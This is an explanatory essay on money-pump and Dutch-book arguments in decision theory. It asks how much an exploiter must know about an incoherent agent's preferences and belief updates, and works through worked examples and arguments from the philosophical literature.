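# Can an adversary exploit incoherence it cannot predict?

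## Money pumps and what the exploiter is assumed to know

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has two standard sets of consistency rules. Expected-utility theory covers preferences and requires an agent to rank uncertain prospects as if it gave each possible outcome a number (its utility), multiplied that number by the outcome's probability and added up the results. Probability theory covers degrees of belief and requires, for instance, that an agent's confidence in a claim and in its denial add up to one. An agent is incoherent when its preferences or beliefs break these rules.

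The usual argument against incoherence is that it costs the agent money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to where it began with less money. A Dutch book is the equivalent for beliefs, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. The exploiter offers these trades or bets to profit from the incoherence. In the usual demonstrations, the exploiter knows exactly where the inconsistency lies and chooses the offers to fit it. Real adversaries often have to guess where it lies, and it is not at all obvious that they can still exploit the agent that way.

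*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the first published example of a money pump, which dates from 1955. A dean can offer a job candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by money when they are far apart, and so has cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The candidate starts with contract A. The dean charges $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate then has the original contract again but is $60 poorer. When making the first offer, the dean says that "a little birdie" has reported the candidate's preferences, and the scheme depends on that information.

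### The three-item pump

In the example, an agent holds A, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers.

| Offer | What the agent prefers | Holding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A and $1 | C to A | C, $1 poorer |
| B in exchange for C and $1 | B to C | B, $2 poorer |
| A in exchange for B and $1 | A to B | A, $3 poorer |

The agent suffers a sure loss, meaning a loss in every possible outcome, because no chance event is involved. The pump only works if the payments are small enough. Rabinowicz spells out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that the agent must still prefer C minus $1 over A, B minus $2 over C minus $1, and A minus $3 over B minus $2. Gustafsson defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so some payment, perhaps a tiny one, will be smaller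 than that margin.

An exploiter who has the agent's preference cycle backwards sells nothing. If the exploiter offers B in exchange for A and $1, the agent refuses because it prefers A to B. Starting the agent with a different item doesn't help, because the agent refuses C when it holds B and refuses A when it holds C.

But the exploiter loses nothing either, and it learns from the refusal. A strict cycle over three items can run in only two directions, so if the exploiter is sure that a cycle exists and that the agent refused the item rather than the price, it now knows to offer C instead.

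### A refused swap and a mistaken bet

Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives a very simple Dutch book. Alan has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial. He therefore regards £0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, and £0.50 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is false. The exploiter sells him both tickets for a total of £1.10. Exactly one pays out, so Alan loses £0.10 whether or not the claim is true.

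Suppose the exploiter has misread Alan, whose credence in the claim is really 0.4. Alan turns down the first ticket as too expensive and buys the second. The exploiter now has £0.50 and owes Alan £1 if the claim turns out false. This is an open position, meaning a holding or bet that the exploiter is left with when a planned series of trades stops early. An exploiter who knows only about Alan's opinions, and nothing about the claim itself, cannot tell whether the position is a good one.

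The exploiter can make a worse mistake by betting in the wrong direction. Textbook Dutch books assume that an agent will take either side of a bet at the price its credence sets. If Alan's credences are 0.4 and 0.5, the exploiter should buy both tickets from him for £0.90 and collect £1. An exploiter who sells him the tickets at those prices takes in £0.90 and owes £1 for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* entry notes that a bookie who reverses the direction of the bets guarantees the incoherent agent a win. Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, calls the argument based on this guaranteed win a "Czech Book" argument.

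The asymmetry comes from how the agent responds to the exploiter's mistakes. If the exploiter offers a swap in the wrong direction, the agent refuses because it prefers what it already has, so the mistake does the exploiter no harm. But the agent is indifferent between the two sides of a bet at a price it considers fair, so it has no reason to refuse the side that hurts the exploiter.

Swaps carry some risk for the exploiter. It has to own C and B to offer them, and if the agent stops after one trade, the exploiter is left with $1 and A instead of C. That is harmless if it can resell either item for about the same amount, but if C was worth $50 more to it than A, it has lost $49. The claim that a mistaken swap offer leads to nothing worse than a refusal therefore holds without qualification for the first offer, but holds for later offers only if the exploiter doesn't much mind which items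 it is left with.

### The equal-information rule

Philosophers who use money pumps to argue about rationality require that the exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, say this is because losing to someone with more information is no sign of irrationality. Rabinowicz had earlier called it trivial that even fully rational agents can be exploited when knowledge is unequal.

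Mahtani gives the example of an agent who begins the morning with a credence of ½ that the day's cricket will be cancelled. Dark clouds gather, and by lunchtime the credence is ¾. The agent is not being incoherent, but a bookie who knew at breakfast what the agent would think at lunch could buy a £1 ticket on cancellation from the agent for £0.50 and sell it back for £0.75, making £0.25 whatever the weather did. To exclude such cases, Mahtani lets the bookie see all the agent's current credences, updated in real time, but gives the bookie no special access to future ones. Dutch strategies, which spread their bets over time and depend on how beliefs change, require the bookie to know a little more. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, similarly assumes that the "cunning bettor" knows the agent's advertised odds but has no information about the world that the agent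 lacks.

The rule strictly limits what the exploiter may know about the world, but it allows the exploiter to know all of the agent's preferences and credences, on the grounds that the agent knows them too.

Granting the exploiter this much knowledge does no harm to an argument about rationality. Armendt holds that the betting story only dramatises a flaw that is there anyway, which is that the agent values the same option in two different ways. The flaw remains even if cunning bettors don't exist. But the exploitation must actually happen for a particular agent to lose money this way, or for competition to weed out incoherent agents.

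Real adversaries depart from the rule in both directions. Some know more than the agent does, including about the agent itself. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models firms that write contracts for consumers, some of whom have preferences that change over time. Consumers who foresee this change do exactly as well as those with consistent preferences. Only the naive, who don't foresee it, end up worse off, because the firm uses knowledge about them that they lack themselves.

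Other adversaries know less than the rule allows, and sometimes even a full list of the agent's credences is not enough. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a mathematical conjecture that is provable. The agent is incoherent, because probability theory gives logical truths a probability of 1. But a bookie who sees the 0.5 and cannot settle the conjecture either won't know which side of the bet to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites cases like this, where making a book would require very complicated logic, as a reason to think that incoherent odds may go unexploited even when the agent has to bet.

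### Foresight and the persistent exploiter

The equal-information rule creates a difficulty for money pumps. If the agent knows what the exploiter knows, it knows which offers are coming. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that such an agent would stop trading. Rabinowicz makes this objection precise with backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the present.

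In the $1 pump, the agent sees that at the third offer it would trade B for A and finish with A, $3 poorer. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping C, $1 poorer, and finishing with A, $3 poorer. It prefers C, so it would refuse the second offer. That makes the first offer a choice between keeping A and getting C for $1, and it accepts. It trades only once and ends up with something it prefers to what it had.

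Rabinowicz then got around the objection by making the exploiter persistent. There are three rounds of offers, and if the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round. In the last round the agent accepts whatever it is offered. Knowing this, the agent sees that refusing in the second round would only leave it one step further back in the cycle at the end, with a holding it likes less. So it accepts in the second round too, and by the same reasoning in the first. It makes all three trades and loses $3, despite foreseeing the loss.

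Critics of backward induction reply that it requires the agent to keep trusting its future rationality even at points it could reach only by having acted irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer with a simpler scheme, the Upfront Money Pump. The exploiter first offers to let the agent pay a small sum, say $1, to keep A and receive no more offers. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers to exchange A for B at no charge, and if it declines again, to exchange A for C at no charge. The agent would accept C at the last offer, so at the second it would take B, which it prefers to C. The first offer is therefore a choice between A less $1 and B, and the agent pays the $1 to keep A.

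This scheme also requires the exploiter to know which way the cycle runs. If the exploiter offers C second and B third, the agent would refuse B at the end and take C in the middle. Since it prefers C to A, it declines to pay at the start. The agent ends up with C, and the exploiter earns nothing.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* offers another pump, based on dominance reasoning, that is designed to survive the foresight objection. The forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* opens with the objection that a sensible agent would look at the whole tree of offers, pick an acceptable end point and stick to it. Gustafsson answers that an agent partway through has no reason to care about a plan that no longer serves its original purpose. Rabinowicz accepts that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable but denies that this alone proves them irrational.

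For judging exposure, it matters more that the foresight defence requires the agent to know the schedule of offers, so that it can reason backwards. A real adversary can keep that schedule secret. If the agent then takes each offer as it comes, it is open to the ordinary three-trade pump, and the exploiter needs no special persistence. The exploiter still needs to know the direction of the cycle, and the agent's choices must stay the same for long enough.

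### Incoherence and unpredictability

An incoherent agent need not be erratic. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, and who prefers less sugar when there is no difference to taste. This person therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the difference between one lump and three is noticeable, and the drinker prefers three because they like sweet coffee. These preferences form a cycle, and they can stay the same every morning for decades.

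Laboratory evidence suggests that cycles of this regular kind exist. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported "consistent and predictable intransitivities" under specified conditions. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries over which preferences might cycle, and found that cycles can be the most common pattern, even after they considered random but transitive choice as an explanation. Both experiments used conditions chosen to elicit cycles, so they show that regular incoherence is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is.

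A coherent agent can be impossible to predict. If it is indifferent between A and B, it may toss a coin each time someone asks it to choose. No one can make money from this, because the agent won't pay to swap either one for the other.

Suppose an agent draws one of three rankings at random before each choice: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Each ranking is transitive, but the agent will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so its majority choices form a cycle. Regenwetter and Dana warn against inferring from such a cycle that the underlying preferences are intransitive. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), they and a colleague re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that much of the evidence for intransitive choice fits a mixture of transitive rankings. Still, being coherent at each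 moment doesn't fully protect an agent. If it redraws its ranking between offers, it may pay $1 to trade A for C and, an hour later, pay $1 to get A back.

The first of three departures from the textbook case is noisy incoherence, in which the agent's choices vary at random when someone repeats the same offer. The exploiter can no longer count on finishing a round, so the agent usually faces an expected loss (a loss on average) instead of a sure one. The exploiter profits on average only if its gains from completed rounds exceed its losses from unfinished ones, and those losses can be large, particularly with bets.

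Hidden incoherence is stable, but the exploiter does not know where it is. Even a complete record of past choices may not reveal all of it. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), which concerns a measure of how much money a trader could make from inconsistent purchases, reports that listing every exploitable cycle becomes practically impossible in larger datasets. An exploiter needs only one profitable cycle, so its success depends on how much effort it takes to find one.

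With shifting incoherence, the inconsistency changes over time, so what the exploiter learned last month may be wrong today. Whether the exploiter profits depends on whether it can find the inconsistency and complete the trades before the inconsistency changes, and on what it is holding if the change comes partway through.

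## Set out the knowledge that exploitation requires

An exploiter can know what an agent prefers or believes now, how those preferences or beliefs will change, and the facts the bets are about. The three-item money pump requires knowing only the agent's present preferences, provided they don't change before the last trade. Exploitation is harder when the agent's beliefs change partway through, because some trades then happen at prices the agent hasn't set yet.

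Philosophers have worked out the knowledge required most fully for one Dutch strategy, which targets agents who don't conditionalize. An agent conditionalizes if, on becoming certain of E and nothing more, it sets its new credence in H to its old credence in H given E. That conditional credence is the agent's fair price for a $1 bet on H that is refunded if E turns out false. In *Why conditionalize?*, David Lewis recalls writing up the argument as a course handout in 1972 because he thought it was well known but couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973, with credit to Lewis, and Lewis published his own paper in 1999.

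### The strategy with numbers

Vera is an investor. Her credence that a new drug will succeed in its trial (E) is 0.5, and her credence that the regulator will approve it (H), given a successful trial, is 0.6. If the trial succeeds and she conditionalizes, her credence in H will become 0.6. A bookie knows that she will instead overreact and jump to 0.8.

Before the trial results come out, the bookie buys two tickets from Vera. One costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the regulator approves the drug, but lapses if the trial fails. The other costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if the trial fails. If the trial succeeds, he sells the approval ticket back to her for $0.80.

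| The bookie's trades | Trial succeeds | Trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ticket, bought at $0.60 | Resale at $0.80: +$0.20 | Refund: $0 |
| Ticket against the trial, bought at $0.10 | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

Vera considers every price fair at the moment she trades, but she loses $0.10 either way. The bookie uses the ticket against the trial only to spread his profit across both outcomes. Without it, he would make $0.20 if the trial succeeded and nothing if it failed. In general, his sure gain is Vera's credence in E multiplied by the gap between her new credence in H and her old credence in H given E, here 0.5 × 0.2.

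The bookie needs no opinion about the drug, because he collects the same $0.10 whatever the trial's real chance of success. But he needs to know Vera's current credences to set the first two prices, and he needs to hear the trial result when she does. Above all, he needs to know beforehand that she will overshoot.

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla explicitly assumes this last item, that the bookie knows before the evidence arrives whether the agent's new credence will be above or below the old conditional one. If he knows only the direction, he can sometimes win and never lose, by skipping the ticket against the trial and waiting. To win in every case, he must also know roughly how far Vera will move. If she moves only to 0.65, the trades in the table cost him $0.05 when the trial succeeds. With a ticket against the trial one-fifth the size (paying $0.04, bought at $0.02),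 he would have been $0.03 ahead after a success and $0.02 ahead after a failure. So a safe lower estimate of the move is enough.

### When Vera may move either way

Now suppose that after a successful trial Vera is as likely to drop to 0.4 as to jump to 0.8, and the bookie can't tell which it will be. If she drops and he sells the approval ticket back at $0.40, he loses $0.20 on it and another $0.10 on the ticket against the trial. Half of the successes now bring him $0.10 and the other half cost him $0.30, while failures still bring him $0.10. If the trial really succeeds half the time, his average gain is zero.

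He doesn't have to sell at $0.40, though. Suppose the regulator approves 60% of drugs that get this far, whatever Vera thinks. The ticket is then worth $0.60, and a bookie who keeps it when she drops loses only $0.10 on average in those cases. Over all cases he gains $0.05. He does better if he also buys a second ticket from her at the low price.

| If Vera drops to 0.4, the bookie | Average gain if her swings are noise | Average gain if her swings track the truth | Worst outcome |
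|---|---|---|---|
| sells at $0.40 | $0 | $0 | −$0.30 |
| keeps the ticket | $0.05 | $0 | −$0.70 |
| keeps it and buys another at $0.40 | $0.10 | $0 | −$1.10 |

Because the bookie can't predict Vera's swings, he can no longer guarantee that she loses, but she still faces an expected loss if the swings are noise. He now carries risk, and he also depends on the actual approval rate being 60% even when Vera is gloomy. He might get that figure from Vera herself, by trusting the estimate of 0.6 she made before the trial over her current one.

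That trust can be misplaced. Vera may drop to 0.4 because she read the trial report and noticed the side effects, so the chance of approval really is 0.4 when she is gloomy and 0.8 when she is keen. The ticket the bookie keeps is then worth $0.40, and his average gain returns to zero. A bookie who sees only Vera's credences sees the same numbers whether or not the trust is misplaced.

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, gives the general result behind this. In his example, a meteorologist assigns probabilities to where a hurricane has hit: 60% to Panama City, 20% to Pensacola, 15% to Mobile and 5% to Biloxi. She then learns that it hit Florida, which leaves Panama City and Pensacola. Conditionalization requires her to raise Panama City to 75%. If she always moves to 70% instead, a bookie can sell her a ticket on Panama City beforehand for $0.75, refundable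 if the hurricane missed Florida, and buy it back for $0.70 if it didn't. If she sometimes moves to 70% and sometimes to 80%, and wavers in the same way over Mobile when she learns that the hurricane missed Florida, she never adopts the required probabilities, but Pettigrew proves that no Dutch strategy works against her.

Vera is safe from a sure loss because her old credences are a weighted average of the new ones she might adopt. It is as if she had learned some further fact that tipped her one way or the other. The weights need not match how often she goes each way. Suppose she jumps to 0.8 nine times in ten and drops to 0.4 the tenth time. She is still safe from a sure loss, because her old credence of 0.6 lies between the two values. But a bookie who resells at whatever price he finds makes $0.06 on average when the trial succeeds and $0.10 when it fails. To do this, he needs to know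 which way Vera usually moves, but he doesn't need to know anything about the drug.

Randomness also doesn't help Vera if all her possible new credences are on the same side of her current one. If she moves at random from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, the bookie buys at $0.60 and knows he can resell for at least $0.70. To escape the Dutch strategy, she has to be unpredictable in the direction of her change as well as its size.

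Another of Pettigrew's theorems shows that any single update in which the agent becomes certain of what it has learned fits some random rule that no Dutch strategy can exploit, however odd the rest of the update looks. One strange update of this kind therefore doesn't prove that a bookie could have arranged a sure loss. To judge exposure, an assessor needs a series of updates long enough to show which way the agent tends to err.

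Pettigrew also compares updating rules by how well an agent expects them to guide a later decision, given her earlier credences. If a chance process picks the new credence, she never expects the random rule to do better than conditionalization, and for some decisions she expects it to do worse. Vera's average loss of $0.05 is an example. But if the earlier Vera may also have opinions about what her own swings would indicate, a random rule can be as good as any other, as it is when she has read the report.

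### Agents who follow no rule

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, went further. According to Kvanvig's *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, he held that anyone who follows a rule for revising beliefs must follow a Bayesian one, but that a rational person need not follow a rule. If a person has no rule, the bookie has none from which to predict how their beliefs will change. Kvanvig considers the position untenable, partly because ordinary reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can undo a previously reasonable conclusion.

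A bookie can exploit a person who follows no rule but still has habits. Almost everyone, without adopting a policy of forgetting, will be less sure a year from now of what they ate for breakfast today. Suppose your credence that it was porridge is 0.99 now and will be 0.6 next year. A bookie can sell you a ticket today for $0.99 that pays $1 if you ate porridge, buy it back next year for $0.60, and keep $0.39 whatever you ate.

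Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* notes that an agent who picks its new beliefs at random is not open to a Dutch strategy. Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) points out that Lewis's proof covers only agents with a definite response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew's theorem shows that random choices protect the agent only if they fall on both sides of the belief that conditionalizing would give.

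Gallow also describes a loss that only looks like exploitation. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in some claim pays $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Evidence then lowers the credence to 0.4, and the agent pays another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false. It has spent $1.20 and will get back exactly $1. But the evidence might instead have raised its credence, in which case it would not have bought the second ticket, so a bookie who knew no more than the agent could not have planned the loss. A trading record can therefore contain pairs of bets that were certain to lose money together, even though nobody was in a position to exploit the agent.

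The bookie must also know the list of things the agent might learn. Lewis's argument assumes that these exclude one another. Gallow shows that if they can overlap, even an agent who conditionalizes faultlessly is open to a Dutch strategy. Suppose a face-down card is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and an informant will truthfully tell the agent either "not red" or "not blue". An agent who conditionalizes on only the content of the statement will have a credence of ½ in white whichever statement it hears. A bookie who knows that these are the only two possible messages can buy from the agent, for about $0.33, a ticket that pays $1 if the card is white, and sell it back for $0.50 after the informant speaks.

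The agent can protect itself by taking into account that it heard this message rather than the other. If the informant chooses at random when the card is white, the agent's credence in white then stays at one-third. The bookie in this case knows how information reaches the agent, and he exploits the agent's failure to consider that, not a quirk in how it weighs evidence.

### Radical probabilism and the better-informed bookie

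The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a view of rational belief, which he called radical probabilism, around the gaps in Lewis's argument. Abram Demski, who came to similar ideas through work on uncertainty about mathematics, presented the view in a talk in June 2020. Radical probabilism drops two assumptions.

One assumption is that an agent changes its beliefs only by learning a proposition with certainty. Jeffrey thought experience rarely gives us such certainty. Vera might hear the trial result over a bad phone line and become only 90% sure that the trial succeeded. If her credence in approval is 0.6 given success and 0.2 given failure, her new credence in approval should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. This is a Jeffrey update, and conditionalization is the special case in which she becomes completely sure of the result.

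The other assumption is that the agent knows how it would respond to each thing it might learn. An agent that knows this should make either a Bayesian or a Jeffrey update, but one that doesn't has far more freedom. Its beliefs may change greatly from one day to the next simply because it has thought more, and a bookie who can't foresee the change can't construct a Dutch book against it. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* describes the bookie's need to know how the agent will update as a major flaw in the Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating.

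If a bookie can predict anything about which way the agent's beliefs will drift, he can exploit the agent by buying low and selling high. Beliefs that swing back and forth forever are one example of such predictable drift.

After the talk, Phil Hazelden, an audience member, asked what happens if someone else knows how you would update but you don't. Demski agreed that someone with this knowledge can take your money, unless you are at least making Jeffrey updates. He added that this is not properly a Dutch book, because the bookie knows something you don't.

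The exchange with Hazelden matters more than the theory for judging an agent's exposure to exploitation. Under radical probabilism, an agent is not at fault for changes of mind that surprise it, but those changes protect its money only if they surprise the exploiter. Vera may be unable to say how she will react to the next trial result, while a broker who has watched her react to forty earlier ones may have a good idea.

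### A bookie who misreads the agent

So far the bookie has been able to read Vera's credences correctly at every stage. Rescorla asks what happens when the bookie can make mistakes, and the answer differs between two Dutch strategies that look almost the same.

The more fragile one concerns Reflection, a principle that van Fraassen proposed in 1984. If you suppose that your credence in H tomorrow will be r, then your credence in H today, on that supposition, should also be r. Most philosophers find this implausible as a general rule, because you may have good reason to expect tomorrow's opinion to rest on misleading evidence. Van Fraassen nevertheless described a Dutch strategy against anyone who violates it.

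Vera's numbers still work if E is the claim that her own credence in approval will be 0.8 tomorrow, instead of a claim about the trial. She gives E a probability of 0.5. She knows she gets carried away, so her credence in approval given E is only 0.6. The bookie buys a ticket on approval from her for $0.60, to be refunded if E is false. He also pays her $0.10 for a ticket that pays $0.20 if E is false. Tomorrow, if E is true, he sells her a ticket on approval for $0.80. He makes $0.10 in every case.

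But Vera's credence, unlike a trial result, is not public. Suppose it reaches 0.8 and the bookie fails to notice. He doesn't make the final sale, so he has lost $0.10 on one ticket and still holds the other, for which he paid $0.60. If the regulator then rejects the drug, he has lost $0.70 in total and Vera has gained it, so she no longer faces a sure loss.

Rescorla denies that Vera must know her own credences, which is the premise of the argument that fairness entitles the bookie to know them too. A defence attorney who is confident that a client is guilty may convince himself that he isn't confident, and hardly anyone could say whether their credence in something is 0.80 or 0.79.

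Choosing different bets won't make the strategy work either. Rescorla considers situations in which the agent and the bookie both become certain of the same item from a known list, and that item may be false. He proves that in these situations no set of bets inflicts a sure loss on an agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the probability axioms, even if she violates Reflection. Vera, for example, becomes certain of the claim "my credence in approval is now 0.8". Conditionalizing on that claim gives her a credence of 0.6, so the claim is false. When the bookie offers the last ticket at $0.80, she turns it down.

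The strategy against agents who don't conditionalize does better, though it needs a repair. In the drug trial, the announcement of the result might be wrong, and Vera and the bookie might both believe it. In Lewis's version, the final sale is a plain bet on approval. If the trial really failed and the regulator approves the drug anyway, the bookie pays out $1 on a ticket he sold for $0.80 and loses $0.10 overall. Rescorla repairs the strategy by making the final ticket lapse if the trial really failed, and by offering it at $0.80 whatever the announcement says. Vera accepts even after an announcement of failure, because she is then certain that the ticket will lapse and doesn't mind what it costs.

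| Real result | Announced result | Bookie's gain, Lewis's version | Bookie's gain, Rescorla's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Success | Failure | +$0.30 if approved, −$0.70 if not | +$0.10 |
| Failure | Success | −$0.10 if approved, +$0.90 if not | +$0.10 |
| Failure | Failure | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

An agent who follows any definite rule other than conditionalization is therefore open to a sure loss even when everyone may be wrong about the evidence. Rescorla's repaired strategy still assumes that the bookie knows beforehand which way Vera will depart from conditionalization. If he expects her credence to be 0.8 after a reported success and it drops to 0.4 instead, she refuses the final ticket and he is left with an open position.

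Rescorla's notion of a sure loss is also stricter than an assessor needs. He considers an agent whose readings of its own credences will in fact always be right, and a bookie who shares those readings. Van Fraassen's bets then cost the agent money in every outcome that can actually occur. Rescorla still denies that this is a sure loss, because the agent can't rule out having misread itself and so doesn't regard the loss as guaranteed. That may well be the right standard for judging rationality, but Vera loses the $0.10 whether or not she regards the loss as guaranteed.

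Occasional misreadings also remove the bookie's guarantee of a profit but only lower his average gain. Suppose Vera reaches 0.8 half the time, the real chance of approval is then 0.6, and the bookie fails to notice in one such case out of ten. His average gain falls from $0.10 to $0.09. If the chance of approval when she reaches 0.8 is only 0.3, the average falls to $0.075. Even then, he would have to miss 40% of these cases before he stopped making money. So Rescorla's objection defeats the argument for Reflection, but it doesn't make people who violate Reflection safe from a bookie who can bear some risk.

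### Whether such a bookie exists

Christensen (1996) reports that critics of Dutch book arguments in general have complained that no bookie both knows a person's degrees of belief and can force that person to bet. These critics object to deriving rules for rational belief from possible betting losses. An assessor can treat their complaint as two factual questions about a particular agent, who can read or forecast its credences and whether it is free to refuse bets.

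The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes forced betting, in which an agent must announce odds and an opponent then chooses the size and direction of each bet. If the opponent plays to win and makes no mistakes, an incoherent agent can lose everything, but an agent that may decline bets need not lose at all. A Dutch strategy is particularly vulnerable to refusal because it requires the agent to return for later bets. If Vera stops trading once the trial has succeeded, the bookie is holding a ticket that leaves him $0.30 up if the regulator approves the drug and $0.70 down if it doesn't.

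The bookie doesn't have to wait if he has more than one customer. In earlier work Christensen compared a Dutch strategy against one person over time with a set of bets against two people who disagree. If Vera's credence in approval is 0.6 and her brother's is 0.8, a bookie can buy a ticket from her and sell it to him the same afternoon, making $0.20 whatever the regulator decides, even if both of them are coherent. The bookie knows both prices before he bets, so he doesn't have to predict how anyone's mind will change.

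## Check whether posted offers work without knowledge of the agent

Turocy (2005), in *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences*, points out that an exploiter must find out that an agent has cyclic preferences before setting up trades to exploit them, and thinks this may be too much to expect of a real exploiter. In the first money pump, an informant had told the dean about the agent's preferences. But an exploiter who doesn't know which way a cycle runs, or whether there is one, can offer every possible swap and let the agent choose.

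### Six swaps at a dollar each

Suppose a shopkeeper stocks three items, A, B and C, and puts up a notice offering to exchange any one of them plus $1 for either of the others. That makes six posted offers, meaning offers on fixed terms that the exploiter makes without any model of the agent who may take them.

| Swap, for $1 | Agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Agent with the opposite cycle |
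|---|---|---|
| Give A, take C | Accepts | Refuses |
| Give C, take B | Accepts | Refuses |
| Give B, take A | Accepts | Refuses |
| Give A, take B | Refuses | Accepts |
| Give B, take C | Refuses | Accepts |
| Give C, take A | Refuses | Accepts |

If the first agent starts with A, it makes the same three trades as in the ordinary pump and loses $3. The second trades around the cycle in the opposite direction and also loses $3. The shopkeeper can use the same notice for both without knowing beforehand which kind of agent she has, because each agent chooses the three losing swaps itself.

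With n items there are n(n − 1) possible swaps, which is 20 for five items and 90 for ten, but the same one-line notice covers them all. Customers with coherent preferences will use it too. Someone with a fixed ranking of ten items pays at most nine times, each time for something better than anything they have held before. A customer who pays a tenth time must have bought back an item they had already held, which someone with a fixed ranking would never do. The shopkeeper can therefore take quite a lot of money from a customer before she has proof that the customer's preferences form a cycle.

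Her ignorance slows her down. She can see what the customer is holding, so she only has to try the swaps that start from that item. With three items, she makes at most two offers per sale and six per round, while an exploiter who knew the direction would need three per round. With ten items, she makes up to nine offers per sale.

It also matters that the shopkeeper makes the offers one at a time. An agent that holds A and considers the whole notice at once prefers C less $1 to A, A to B less $1, and B less $1 to C less $1, so none of its three options is best. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this inability to settle on an option is the real defect in cyclic preferences, and that being open to exploitation is only a symptom of it. The agent might pay, but it might also do nothing. If the shopkeeper offers only C, the agent has just two options to compare.

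### When the agent stops paying

If we add a fourth item, D, which the agent prefers to A, B and C, the cycle among the other three remains, but once the agent has D it doesn't want to buy anything else. If it sees all the offers at once, it pays $1 for D and stops. If it hears them one at a time in random order and takes the first that improves on what it holds, each purchase is equally likely to be D or the next item in the cycle, so it pays $2 on average before it stops.

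The order can matter more than that. If the shopkeeper always offers the items in the same order and D comes last, the agent always accepts something else before it is offered D, so it keeps cycling through the other items forever. If she picked that order at random, D had a one in four chance of coming last.

The agent also never stops trading if, for every item, there is another that it prefers by more than the fee. Because the number of items is finite, it must eventually return to one it has held before. Suppose it makes 100 payments of $1 in a shop with ten items. It needed at most nine of them to get from its first item to its last, so it spent at least $91 going round in loops.

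Voting theory has the same distinction. *Characterizing the top cycle via strategyproofness* (2023) uses a definition that dates to 1785, in which a Condorcet winner is an alternative that a majority of voters prefers to every other. When there is no Condorcet winner, majority preferences form a cycle among a leading group of options, each of which beats every option outside the group. A short-sighted agent in the shop ends up in the equivalent group and stays there, so the shopkeeper earns nothing in the long run from any cycles outside that group.

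In a third case, the agent is indifferent between D and any of the others, so it won't pay to trade for D or to trade D away. With the same preferences, it then trades around the cycle forever if it starts with A and never trades if it starts with D.

When an agent stops, the shopkeeper learns that no other item is worth $1 more to it than the one it has, unless it has run out of money. She learns much less about how the other items compare with each other. Suppose the agent went from A to C to D and turned nothing down on the way. She knows that it prefers C to A, but not how B compares with either. Ignoring ties, those two comparisons could come out in four ways, one of which makes a cycle.

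To find out, she can take D off the notice. That helps with the next customer of the same kind, or with this one if D is something it uses up, like a cup of coffee. But an agent that still has D will keep it, so she may have to pay the agent to give it up. If it takes $5 to get the agent from D back to A, and there is a cycle that earns her $3 a round, she is $1 ahead after two rounds. If there is no cycle, she gets at most $2 back. (Choosing offers in order to learn about the agent is a larger subject, which belongs with hidden incoherence.)

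### What the shopkeeper still needs

An adversary that posts every swap doesn't need to know the direction of the cycle, but several other conditions must still hold. An assessor can often tell from the trading record which one is not met.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Repeated access to the agent | Payments end after a visit or two, whatever the agent is holding |
| Every margin in the cycle is larger than the fee | The agent always stops at the same item, and starts again if the fee falls |
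| Stock that is cheap to hold or replace | The shelves fill up with the least valuable item, or the fees don't cover the handling |
| An agent that doesn't remember | It stops when the next swap would undo an earlier one |
| An agent that doesn't look ahead | It refuses a swap in the shop that it would accept as a one-off |

Access matters most for pumps that the exploiter can't restart at will. Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, distinguishes a strong pump, which returns both parties to exactly where they were, from a weak pump, in which a lottery is drawn along the way. A strong pump can restart at once and run until the agent's cash runs out or its preferences change. In a weak pump, the agent pays to swap one lottery ticket for another before the draw, then willingly swaps the result for what the first ticket would have given it after the draw. A shopkeeper can post these swaps too,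 but she earns only one fee per draw.

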